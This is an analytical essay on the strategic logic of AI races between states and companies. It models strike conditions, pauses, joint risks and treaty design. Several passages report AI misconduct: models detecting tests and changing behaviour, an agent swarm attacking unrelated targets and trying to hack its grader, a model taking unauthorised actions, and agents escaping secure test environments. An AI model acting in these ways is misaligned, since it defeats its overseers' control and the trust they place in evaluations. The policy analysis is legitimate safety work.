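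Hiding a project would become easier as training AI took less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 40 in five years. A small group of researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. A hidden project would also be harder to bomb, and outsiders could not check whether its safeguards worked. The threat of a strike could therefore result in fewer but more dangerous projects.

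### When both governments see the same danger

An uncontrolled AI would kill both sides, so the government running the project, here called the target, has its own reason to stop if it sees the same danger as the government threatening it.

Suppose W is 1 and C is 2, so that the loser of a safe race gets nothing and an uncontrolled AI is worth −2. Mutual restraint is worth 0.5. If q is the chance of losing control, the project is worth 1 − 3q to the target, which does better to stop once q exceeds about 17%. The threatening government expects to lose 0.5 + 2q if the project continues, compared with mutual restraint. If a strike has a 50% chance of ending the project and itself harms the attacker by 0.5, the strike condition is met once q exceeds 25%.

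| Threatener's estimate of q | Target's estimate of q | Value of the project to the target | Expected benefit of a strike, before its cost of 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.30 | The project continues and no strike pays |
| 50% | 50% | −0.50 | 0.75 | The target stops of its own accord |
| 50% | 5% | 0.85 | 0.75 | The project continues and a strike pays |

The strike makes sense only in the last row, where the governments disagree. Fear of dominance alone would not cause it, because if the threatening government were certain its rival would keep control of the AI, it would expect a benefit of only 0.25 from an attack that costs 0.5.

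Scher and colleagues want military action to remain available so that the agreement can deter even a government that wrongly thinks a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial. A government that already expected a disaster would not need to be deterred.

Even when both governments agree about the danger, a strike can still follow if the target also fears its rival. Suppose that both put q at 30%, but the target thinks its rival will secretly carry on if the target stops. The target then expects stopping to be worth 0 and going ahead to be worth 0.1, and the other government would gain from a strike. With these numbers, this can happen whenever both put q between 25% and 33%. If neither government minded coming second, W would be 0 and mutual restraint would be worth 1. A target that acknowledged any risk of losing control would then stop, however little it trusted its rival.

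The result also depends on force having a high cost. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China under which each side could destroy computers that the other had built since the deal. One method is a kill switch held by the rival, which would be far less violent than an airstrike. But if a state could shut down a project with 90% reliability at a cost of only 0.05, it would gain by doing so even if both governments put q at zero, because the fear of dominance would be reason enough. The rival's own switch should deter the state from doing this.

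### How far evidence could settle the dispute

Evidence could in principle end a dispute about whether an AI will stay under control, because the dispute is about a fact, whereas better information does not solve a commitment problem.

The two governments would not have to agree completely. In the example, a strike stops being worthwhile if the threatening government lowers its estimate from 50% to 24%, even if the target's estimate stays at 5%. If the target instead raises its estimate from 5% to 18%, it will want to stop, provided it trusts the other side to hold back too.

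The evidence that would settle the matter may not arrive in time. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A good test result might therefore reassure the target without persuading its rival. Scher and colleagues would want years of success at solving safety problems before lifting a ban, but an intelligence recursion might take months.

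In *Refining MAIM*, Abecassis notes that this uncertainty could make some governments hesitate to risk an attack they could not justify, and lead others to assume the worst and attack early. Governments that attack early would endanger even a safe project, whose owner might have no quick way to prove that it was safe.

Governments also have reasons to lie about how dangerous an AI is. A state that wants supremacy will say that its own AI is safe, and one that wants to hold back a rival will say that the rival's AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky recognized this problem in his 2023 article, writing that China would have to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Beijing would have little reason to believe Washington's warnings while American companies were running similar projects.

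Some of the disagreement may be about values rather than facts. Suppose both governments put q at 20%, but the target sets C at 1 and the threatening government sets it at 9. The project is worth 0.6 to the target, more than mutual restraint. The threatening government expects to lose 2.3 if the project continues, so an attack with a 50% chance of success has an expected benefit of 1.15, more than twice its cost. No experiment would resolve this difference. People also differ about what they would give up by waiting. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's article, one commenter argued that someone who thinks only superintelligence can cure ageing would regard a thirty-year ban as mass manslaughter.

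A dispute over safety is still easier to resolve than a commitment problem. When a government changes its mind about the danger, its interests change too, so nobody has to hold it to a promise. But this may not help much in a crisis, when both sides have a few weeks to settle a question that researchers have argued about for decades.

### What makes this strike more or less likely

Fear of losing control can make a government much more willing to risk nuclear war. As before, a government that fears only dominance and values nuclear war at −5 will accept about a 7% risk of war for an 80% chance of stopping the project. The table adds the fear of an uncontrolled AI, an outcome the government values at −9.

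| Attacker's estimate of q | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 73% |
| above 71% | 100% |

If the government puts the risk of losing control at 1%, that risk hardly affects its decision. Above 71%, it would prefer the certainty of nuclear war to letting the project continue, much as Yudkowsky recommends. This ranking assumes that some people would survive the war and that the attack could prevent superintelligence, not just delay it until the survivors' grandchildren built it.

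A state that attacks out of this fear can also hope for more help from other countries. They may not care much which superpower dominates, and some would prefer the one under attack. But an AI that killed everyone would kill their people too, so they have reason to share intelligence, cut off supplies of chips and refuse to join any retaliation. Their support would make a strike easier and less risky, and might make one unnecessary, since sanctions work better when more countries take part.

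Some people inside the programme may help too. An engineer who thinks it will kill their family has a strong reason to betray it, unlike one who wants their country to win and expects the programme to bring victory. Scher and colleagues therefore propose asylum for whistleblowers and their relatives, and secure channels for reporting hidden chips or forbidden research.

But third states will help only if they agree with the attacker about the danger. If they think the project is safe, they will see the strike as a superpower bombing a competitor. Their support also depends on who is attacking whom. The United States and China could probably count on wide support if they acted together against North Korea, but if either acted against the other, it would divide the world.

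Rendall and colleagues apply the "unilateralist's curse" to AI development. When several actors can each go ahead alone, the least cautious one determines the outcome, so a reckless project becomes more likely as the number of capable actors grows. By the same reasoning, the chance of an attack rises with the number of governments able to launch one. If ten governments can strike, the most frightened of them may do so even though the other nine consider the danger acceptable.

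A single strike of this kind is unlikely to be enough, and this is the greatest obstacle to it. A state that fears losing control has to stop every sufficiently advanced project anywhere. A laggard that fears only dominance has to stop its rival, perhaps more than once if the rival rebuilds, but it can ignore a project in a friendly country. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky points out that if one company closed, its competitors would buy the chips and hire the researchers. He writes that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity; everyone would die slightly later.

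Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably reach the same point within a couple of years.

A strike that is worthwhile against one project may not be worthwhile if another will follow. In the example where the threatening government puts q at 50%, a strike has an expected benefit of 0.75 and a loss of 0.5. Suppose a second, equally dangerous project will follow, and a strike on it would also have a 50% chance of success. The chance of stopping both is only 25%, which lowers the expected benefit to 0.375, less than the loss from the first strike alone. Unless the delay is valuable in itself, the government should not launch the first strike.

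A government that thinks this through will want a way to stop all the projects at once. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, which might force a country that cheated to spend a decade or more rebuilding and give everyone else time to respond without bombing. They chose to keep the chips under supervision instead so that people could go on using existing AI. This shortens the warning time if a country breaks the agreement, which makes it more likely that others will have to decide quickly whether to use force.

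## Whether fear of losing control restrains a state's own project

A government that would bomb a foreign data centre for fear of an uncontrolled AI probably has similar data centres at home. If the technology is dangerous abroad, the government's own project may be dangerous too.

A state that fears only a rival's dominance has reason to build faster, and only the prospect of an attack might make it stop. If W is 1, racing alone brings a safe win worth 1, compared with 0.5 for mutual restraint. If an attack would leave the state with −1 instead, the state would hold back only if it thought the chance of an attack was above 25%. This restraint lasts only as long as the rival can strike, so the state has a strong incentive to harden its data centres and carry on.

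Fear of losing control can stop a state's own project without any outside threat, but only if the state believes that the project is dangerous and that stopping it would lower the total risk. Katzke and Futerman discuss the scholar Nathan Sears's argument that a threat to humanity also threatens national survival, since no state can outlive humanity. Sears therefore thinks that states' failure to remove such threats is a problem for theories that say states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state may still go ahead with its project if it thinks defeat is more likely than losing control.

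### The combined risk of two projects

Suppose two rivals both build superintelligence. The safer project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, the riskier one has a 20% chance, and the two risks are independent. The chance that both stay under control is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, so the chance of catastrophe is 28%.

| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both continue | 28% |
| Only the safer side pauses | 20% |
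| Only the riskier side pauses | 10% |
| Both pause | 0% |

The safer side lowers the total risk by only 8 percentage points if it pauses alone. The reduction is not the full 10 points because there is a 2% chance that both projects would have failed, in which case the rival's AI still causes a catastrophe.

Pausing alone lowers the risk of an uncontrolled AI by those 8 points, from 28% to 20%, but the safer side gives up its chance of keeping up with its rival. Let W, the value of a safe win, be 1, and let C be the harm from an uncontrolled AI. Suppose also that two controlled superintelligences would leave the rivals equal, with 0.5 each. If both continue, the safer side can expect 0.72 × 0.5 − 0.28C. If it pauses alone, it gets nothing when the rival keeps control and −C when the rival doesn't, so it can expect −0.2C. Pausing alone is better only if C is above 4.5. A government that considers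 an uncontrolled AI three times as bad as a safe win is good will therefore continue, even though it would much prefer a joint pause.

The riskier side would save 18 points by pausing alone, so it should do so once C is above 2. But its project may be riskier because it takes the danger less seriously.

Both thresholds depend heavily on W. If nuclear weapons would preserve the loser's independence and W is 0.3, the safer side should pause alone once C is above 0.65, and the riskier side should do so even if C is zero.

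The risks may not be independent, however. Two projects that use the same training methods could fail for the same reason. If the safer project would fail only when the riskier one also failed, the combined risk would be 20%, and pausing the safer project alone would not reduce it. But a race could make a project riskier. If the rival cut corners to keep up and its risk rose from 20% to 30%, the combined risk would be 37%. A pause that persuaded the rival to slow down again would then lower the combined risk by 17 percentage points, to 20%.

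### The claim to be the careful side

The simplest way for a state to exempt its own project from restraint is to say that it is more careful than its rivals. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a detailed version of this argument for AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the chance of disaster is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He expects the risks to be very small if developers make the right choices.

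Amodei also argues that a careful company can push its competitors to improve, and he calls this a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

He is right that developers can change the risk, but a state can lower the combined risk only so far by making its own project safer. If the safer side in the example halved its own risk to 5%, the combined risk would fall from 28% to 24%, and eliminating its own risk entirely would still leave the 20% risk from the rival's project.

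A careful project could reduce the danger more if its AI could stop one that had escaped from someone else. Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. In the example, continuing would be safer than pausing alone if the safer side's AI, while under control, could stop the rival's escaped AI more than 44% of the time. But an AI that could defeat a rogue superintelligence might also be able to defeat the rival's armed forces, so the rival would have reason to see even a sincere safety project as a bid for dominance.

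Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to set an example, it draws others into the race. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can still set an example from second place, though with less effect.

Incidents in 2026 are another reason to be wary of developers' confidence in themselves. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did little economic damage. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take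 over the entire internet. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for a comfortable lead, the leader can race ahead, slow down near the end to make its AI safe, and still finish first, so it doesn't have to be unusually careful early on.

Before criticising the case for a race, *Against racing to AGI* sets out a related argument that slowing AI development could also slow the work of making it safe. Research on *alignment*, which means making AI act as its designers intend, may depend on advanced models. Researchers need such models to study and might also use them as assistants. OpenAI, for example, once planned to build an automated alignment researcher with human-level ability and use it to align stronger systems.

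Amodei accepts much of this but now thinks it supports a slowdown. In his September essay, he writes that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying alignment with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

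A year or two is longer than the leading companies' lead over their rivals. Amodei writes in his November essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI helped with the research.

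Suppose that each year of safety work halves a risk that starts at 20%. A leader that spent all of a nine-month lead on safety would reduce the risk to about 12%. Reducing it to 1% would take more than four years.

A longer lead would make a desperate rival more likely to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival that thinks it can win must be close behind. In a race that close, nearly all resources would go into building superintelligence, and the leader would have no time for safety.

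Katzke and Futerman also observe that a decisive advantage would probably require a jump in AI ability too sudden for the other side to keep up. Methods of control would have to improve just as fast. People who expect the largest reward for coming first should therefore also expect a high risk of losing control.

A state that already has a lead can reduce the risk of losing control by using that lead to slow down. Racing to gain a lead is harder to justify because, as *Against racing to AGI* points out, racing means giving up some safety for speed. A government that raced because it feared its rival also might not be willing to let that rival catch up.

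### Whether someone will build it anyway

The third argument is that stopping achieves nothing because others will continue. Anthropic made this argument in June 2026, when it declined to call for an immediate pause by a single developer. According to Quartz (2026), the company argued that such a pause would change who leads the field without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. It said a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to stop together and check on each other. It also said that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continued during a pause could inherit the lead.

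A state that pauses alone removes only part of the risk. In the two-project example, a pause by the safer side removes 8 of the original 28 points of risk and leaves 20. The rival's decision may also depend on what the first side does. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but finds that certainty implausible and notes that a state can influence its opponent's choice. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

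Suppose the rival is certain to continue if the safer side continues, but has a 50% chance of joining if the safer side pauses. Pausing would then cut the risk from 28% to 10%, and the value of C above which the safer side does better to pause would fall from 4.5 to about 0.6. Even with a 20% chance that the rival joins, the threshold falls to about 2.2. A state that cares about losing control should therefore want to find out whether its rival would join a pause.

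Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Under this plan, if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. The attempt could use up part of the American lead, which matters more to someone who thinks the lead is short and coming second would be disastrous. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

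Some of those who call a race inevitable may have helped to start it. *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* describes an Axios interview in which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argued that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years. He thought the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

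### From racing to calls for a slowdown

Companies that build advanced AI weigh the same arguments as states, although their rivals include other companies in the same country. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* found that many industry leaders favoured racing. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that a more democratic world depended on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones. OpenAI also argued that some regulations, such as rules on copyrighted material, would make it harder for the United States to compete with China.

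In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its models reached a certain level of ability and it could not be sure that they would be safe. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. One of the criticisms that quickly followed, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. The statement cited a reason they had not done so, "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

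Amodei's September essay went further, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of an employee, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits to progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step, which lets evaluators check whether a company is keeping its promises but does not slow it down. The other two steps would limit the pace of AI, but they depended on other companies and governments.

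Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs did not object to any company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

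If the courts agreed with the plaintiffs, companies could pause separately but could not agree to pause together. In the two-project example, the safer side could still reduce the risk to 20%, but the two sides could not agree to reduce it to zero. A government could still require both to stop. Amodei had anticipated the problem and written that it would help if the US government mediated or at least enabled talks between companies.

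In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit on the development of new models, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Developers would not go past the limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that a naive comparison of perplexity would make Anthropic's models seem closer to the limit. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

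### What developers held back

Companies did sometimes pause training on their own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Among leading developers, only OpenAI had revealed such a pause before. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

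These pauses show that fear of losing control can lead a developer to stop its own work even while its competitors continue. But the developers had just seen their systems misbehave, and Anthropic's pause lasted only weeks. A state that feared superintelligence would have to stop before any such incident and stay stopped for much longer.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates, saying that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new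 models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic announced a longer delay six days later. It had put off *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where the leaders are so close together.

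Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. The delay has little effect because the company's other research continues. The group was more impressed by Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help build later ones. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would add about two months.

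### Misuse and commercial motives

A company may hold back a model for reasons other than fear of losing control of it, such as fear that criminals would use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Keeping the model inside the company largely prevents this misuse unless the model is stolen, but the model could still escape or build a more dangerous successor. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A decision not to release a model is therefore weaker evidence that a company fears losing control than a decision not to train it.

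Even Anthropic's six-week delay was meant both to improve its model's alignment, which addresses loss of control, and to protect the model's weights from theft. A company that feared only Chinese dominance would also want better protection against theft.

The commercial motives are harder to separate from concern about safety, because Amodei could be sincere about the danger and still benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for one. A joint slowdown could protect the leading company's position, and Amodei's September essay presents it as a way to gain time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

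A company that slows down alone has more to lose, so its restraint is more convincing. The six-week delay is somewhat convincing by this standard. Anthropic announced it eleven days after its stock market debut, when it had already raised $81 billion but also had new shareholders to satisfy. Employees at several leading companies told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

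Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Some insiders who spoke to Axios already wanted training to stop, but the people who could order a stop were not convinced.

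## What happens when a state holds both fears

A government that takes superintelligence seriously could easily hold both fears. If it thinks a rival's AI could defeat its armed forces, it has to worry about what the rival will order the AI to do and whether the AI will obey. Katzke and Futerman argue that these worries are connected, so anyone who finds the first overwhelming should be alarmed by the second.

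### Why the fears tend to rise together

The case for racing rests on the premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman ask what this premise implies about losing control, without trying to refute it.

One implication is that losing control would be worse. An AI that could overwhelm the superpowers' armies could also overwhelm the state that built it. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need people to operate them, a superintelligence could act by itself, and much of its military value would come from that ability.

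The premise that AI would give its owner a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely. Such an AI would have to beat existing armies and every other advanced AI of its time, including those of any coalition that formed against it. If progress were slow, rivals would have comparable systems. The leader's AI would therefore have to improve extremely fast, perhaps because AI had taken over AI research. Engineers would have little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems might fail on a far more capable one. Katzke and Futerman argue only that loss of control is more likely if the premise is true than if it is false, and take no position on how likely it is overall.

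On the value scale, whatever raises W also raises C and q. But a larger W increases the risk a government will accept. Suppose coming second would be fairly mild, with W at 0.2 and C at 2. A government whose only alternative was to come second would accept up to a 6.7% risk of losing control. If a sudden decisive advantage raised W to 1 and C to 9, it would accept up to 10%. The premise therefore strengthens the case for restraint only if it also raises q by more than half. Katzke and Futerman's reasons suggest a larger increase, but they don't estimate it.

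Limited experimental evidence suggests that the fear of losing can outweigh a known danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it, and their choices also depended on their opponent's earlier choices. The participants had much less at stake than governments do, but a losing government would feel the same temptation.

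### If the advantage comes gradually

The argument about likelihood depends on how fast AI progresses. Katzke and Futerman doubt that slow progress would produce a decisive advantage. The losing side would see the result coming and could attack or steal the technology. Slow improvements also tend to spread across borders, so a country can remain competitive without being at the frontier.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models this spread of ideas. In the model, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, though this figure comes from assumptions and not from measurement. If the leader stopped its ideas from leaking, the follower would at first move at less than a fifth of its former speed, so a gradual lead could become decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that an intelligence recursion could outpace rivals without being explosive,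 and that the first mover's advantage might last for years or indefinitely.

In this case W could still reach 1, but q might be much lower because developers would have time to test each generation of AI before building the next. The argument about severity still holds, since the finished AI would be just as powerful if it escaped. Slow progress has its own dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an army that relied on AI could not give it up without being outmatched. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made them complacent about deterrence.

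Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strong against someone who wants to race because they expect a sudden leap. It is weaker against someone who expects one country to pull steadily ahead, because that person can fear dominance a great deal and loss of control only a little without contradicting themselves.

### One expression for both fears

The loss L in the strike condition already combines the two fears. If a rival's project goes ahead, a state loses, compared with mutual restraint,

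L = V − (1 − q)(1 − W) + qC

If V is halfway between winning and losing, or 1 − W/2, this simplifies to

L = W/2 + q(1 − W + C)

The first term, W/2, is what the state would lose to a rival that was certain to keep control. The second is the extra loss from the chance that the rival loses control. With C at 2, the total is 0.5 + 2q when W is 1, and 0.1 + 2.8q when W is 0.2. The risk of losing control has a larger effect when W is 0.2 because a safe defeat would leave the state with 0.8, compared with nothing when W is 1.

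The table compares this loss with 1 − q(1 + C) − V, which is what the same state would gain by building superintelligence while its rival held back.

| q | Loss if rival builds (W = 1) | Gain from building alone (W = 1) | Loss if rival builds (W = 0.2) | Gain from building alone (W = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.10 | −0.40 | 0.94 | −0.80 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.20 |
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

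At a 30% risk, each state objects to its rival's project and would also be worse off building its own, so both fears are reasons for mutual restraint. At 10%, the result depends on W. A state that would lose everything by coming second gains by building alone, while one that would lose little still does better by holding back.

### What better control changes

Suppose researchers make AI fully controllable, so that q falls to zero. The loss from a rival's project is then 0.5 if W is 1 and 0.1 if W is 0.2. Each side would gain exactly what the other lost, and they would no longer have a shared disaster to avoid as a reason for restraint. The fear of dominance would remain unless some arrangement also made losing less terrible.

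An advance in control may not prevent an attack either. A strike that costs 0.3 and has an 80% chance of success is worthwhile when L is above 0.375. If W is 1, L never falls below 0.5, so the strike remains worthwhile however much control improves. If W is 0.2, the strike stops being worthwhile once q falls below about 10%.

Better control is still valuable if the rival is going to build superintelligence anyway. With W at 1, reducing the risk from 30% to zero more than halves the loss. Rendall and colleagues argue that every state has an incentive to share alignment solutions, because none has an interest in its rivals losing control. They compare this to the United States telling the Soviet Union about technology that hinders unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

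But sharing could backfire if fear of losing control is the rival's only reason for restraint. Suppose W is 1 and the rival's risk is 20%. Building alone is worth 0.4 to the rival, less than the 0.5 it gets from mutual restraint. If a shared technique cuts the risk to 5%, building alone is worth 0.85, so the rival goes ahead. The payoff to the state that shared the technique falls from 0.5 to −0.1.

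Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a game between two firms. They think the game might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm continuously chooses how fast to develop its AI, while safety research steadily raises the level of ability that is safe. If either firm goes beyond that level, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, but it is stable for the leader to wait for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can be stable.

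But the model also supports safety research, because firms lose less by waiting when safety progresses faster. Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year. If the safe level rises at half the maximum speed of development, the firms do better to advance only as fast as it does once racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. If the safe level rises at 90% of that speed, the threshold falls to 1%. Research encourages restraint when it lets careful developers keep moving, but it encourages racing when it makes reckless development less deadly. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both profit when they advance together, and neither can conquer the other, so the game is closer to a rivalry with a small W.

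Even if a state fully controlled its AI, the few people in command of it could still seize power at home. Citizens therefore have a reason to oppose such a project, though the leaders who would command it may not.

### How the result depends on V

In these figures, the value of mutual restraint is set exactly halfway between winning and losing. A government that cared far more about independence than supremacy might put V at 0.9 even if W were 1. It would then lose 0.9 to a perfectly controlled rival project, so it would have more reason to attack. But it would gain only 0.1 by building alone, so a risk of losing control above about 3% would be enough to stop it. Two such governments could sustain restraint with very little fear of losing control, as long as each believed the other wanted the same.

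V would be lower for a government that thought restraint meant giving up medical cures and economic growth. Suppose W is 0.2 and the government puts V at 0.7. It values a safe defeat at 0.8, so it would rather have its rival build a controllable superintelligence than have nobody build one. It would object only if q exceeded about 4%. For this government, better control would remove the objection entirely.

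### When an agreement rests on one fear

An agreement to stop until AI is controllable, like the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, would end just as the fear of losing control disappeared. If W were still 1, each side would then gain 0.5 by building first. Both would have reason to prepare for the agreement's end, and each would see the other doing so.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that the parties must agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit, because otherwise it is hard to tell when the danger has passed. None of the earlier arms and environmental treaties Finke surveys gives specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of their provisions concern a state that wants to leave before the goal has been met.

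A state may also leave a treaty because of a danger the treaty was not designed to address. When the United States withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". An AI agreement could fail in a similar way if a country outside it started to catch up. Finke recommends letting members withdraw in that case on four months' notice, a period based partly on how quickly a company has built a leading data centre.

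If a treaty has no clause that lets a state leave, international law gives the state only a narrow right to do so. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows withdrawal over a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee it, if the original circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and if the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. If the treaty named solving the control problem as its goal, a solution would hardly count as unforeseen. An unexpected shift in the balance of power might be a better argument for leaving.

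The fear of dominance can also grow during a pause in which nobody cheats. In Gan's model, a pause benefits two countries by reducing the risk of catastrophe and the cost of development, while leaving their relative positions unchanged. The agreement can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains. But both countries keep adding computing power, so a follower that secretly resumed development could catch up with the paused leader more quickly as the pause went on. It would need 12 months at the start, but less than six after two years. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months, or about 25 if both countries also carry out matched, verified safety research. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a pause of five years.

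In this model, countries benefit from safety research by cooperating. A breakthrough that also helped countries outside the agreement could discourage cooperation, because the agreement would have less risk to reduce and countries would have less reason to pay for monitoring.

An agreement based only on the fear of dominance has a different weakness. It could allow both sides to build superintelligence as long as they stayed level. With W at 1 and no risk of losing control, two equal superintelligences would be worth 0.5 to each side, the same as mutual restraint. Suppose both governments then learn that each project has an independent 10% chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 19%, and with C at 2, going ahead is worth only about 0.03 to each side. Both would want to tighten the agreement. But if only one believed the warning, the other might see a demand for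 a halt as an attempt to gain an advantage.

A safety agreement may achieve little if it does not reduce the competition itself. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up. In a scenario where three racing companies have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, requiring them to use a quarter of their computing power for safety lowers the chance to about 54%. A common rule on how much computing power they use to make AI more capable lowers it to about 4%. The companies in the model compete for a commercial prize, but states that fear each other's dominance have an even stronger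 motive to race.

Some proposals for ending a ban address both fears. Scher and colleagues base their draft on the dangers of misaligned superintelligence, geopolitical instability and misuse. According to Finke, their conditions for lifting the ban include a consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. That project could ease the fear of dominance because no single state would own the result. Finke's own recommended conditions cover rogue AI, misuse and catastrophic changes to society but do not explicitly include the balance of power. The parties could meet all of these conditions and still fear that whoever built superintelligence first would rule the others.

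## How threats of sabotage work under each fear

A surprise attack can succeed even if the target never suspected that anyone objected to its project. A threat has to persuade the target to stop beforehand, which demands more of both sides. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI lists seven conditions that a threat must meet:

1. The target cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
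2. The threatener can tell whether the target has crossed it.
3. The threatener can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The threatener is able to do what it threatens.
5. It is willing to do so, despite the cost to itself.
6. The threatened harm outweighs what the target hopes to gain.
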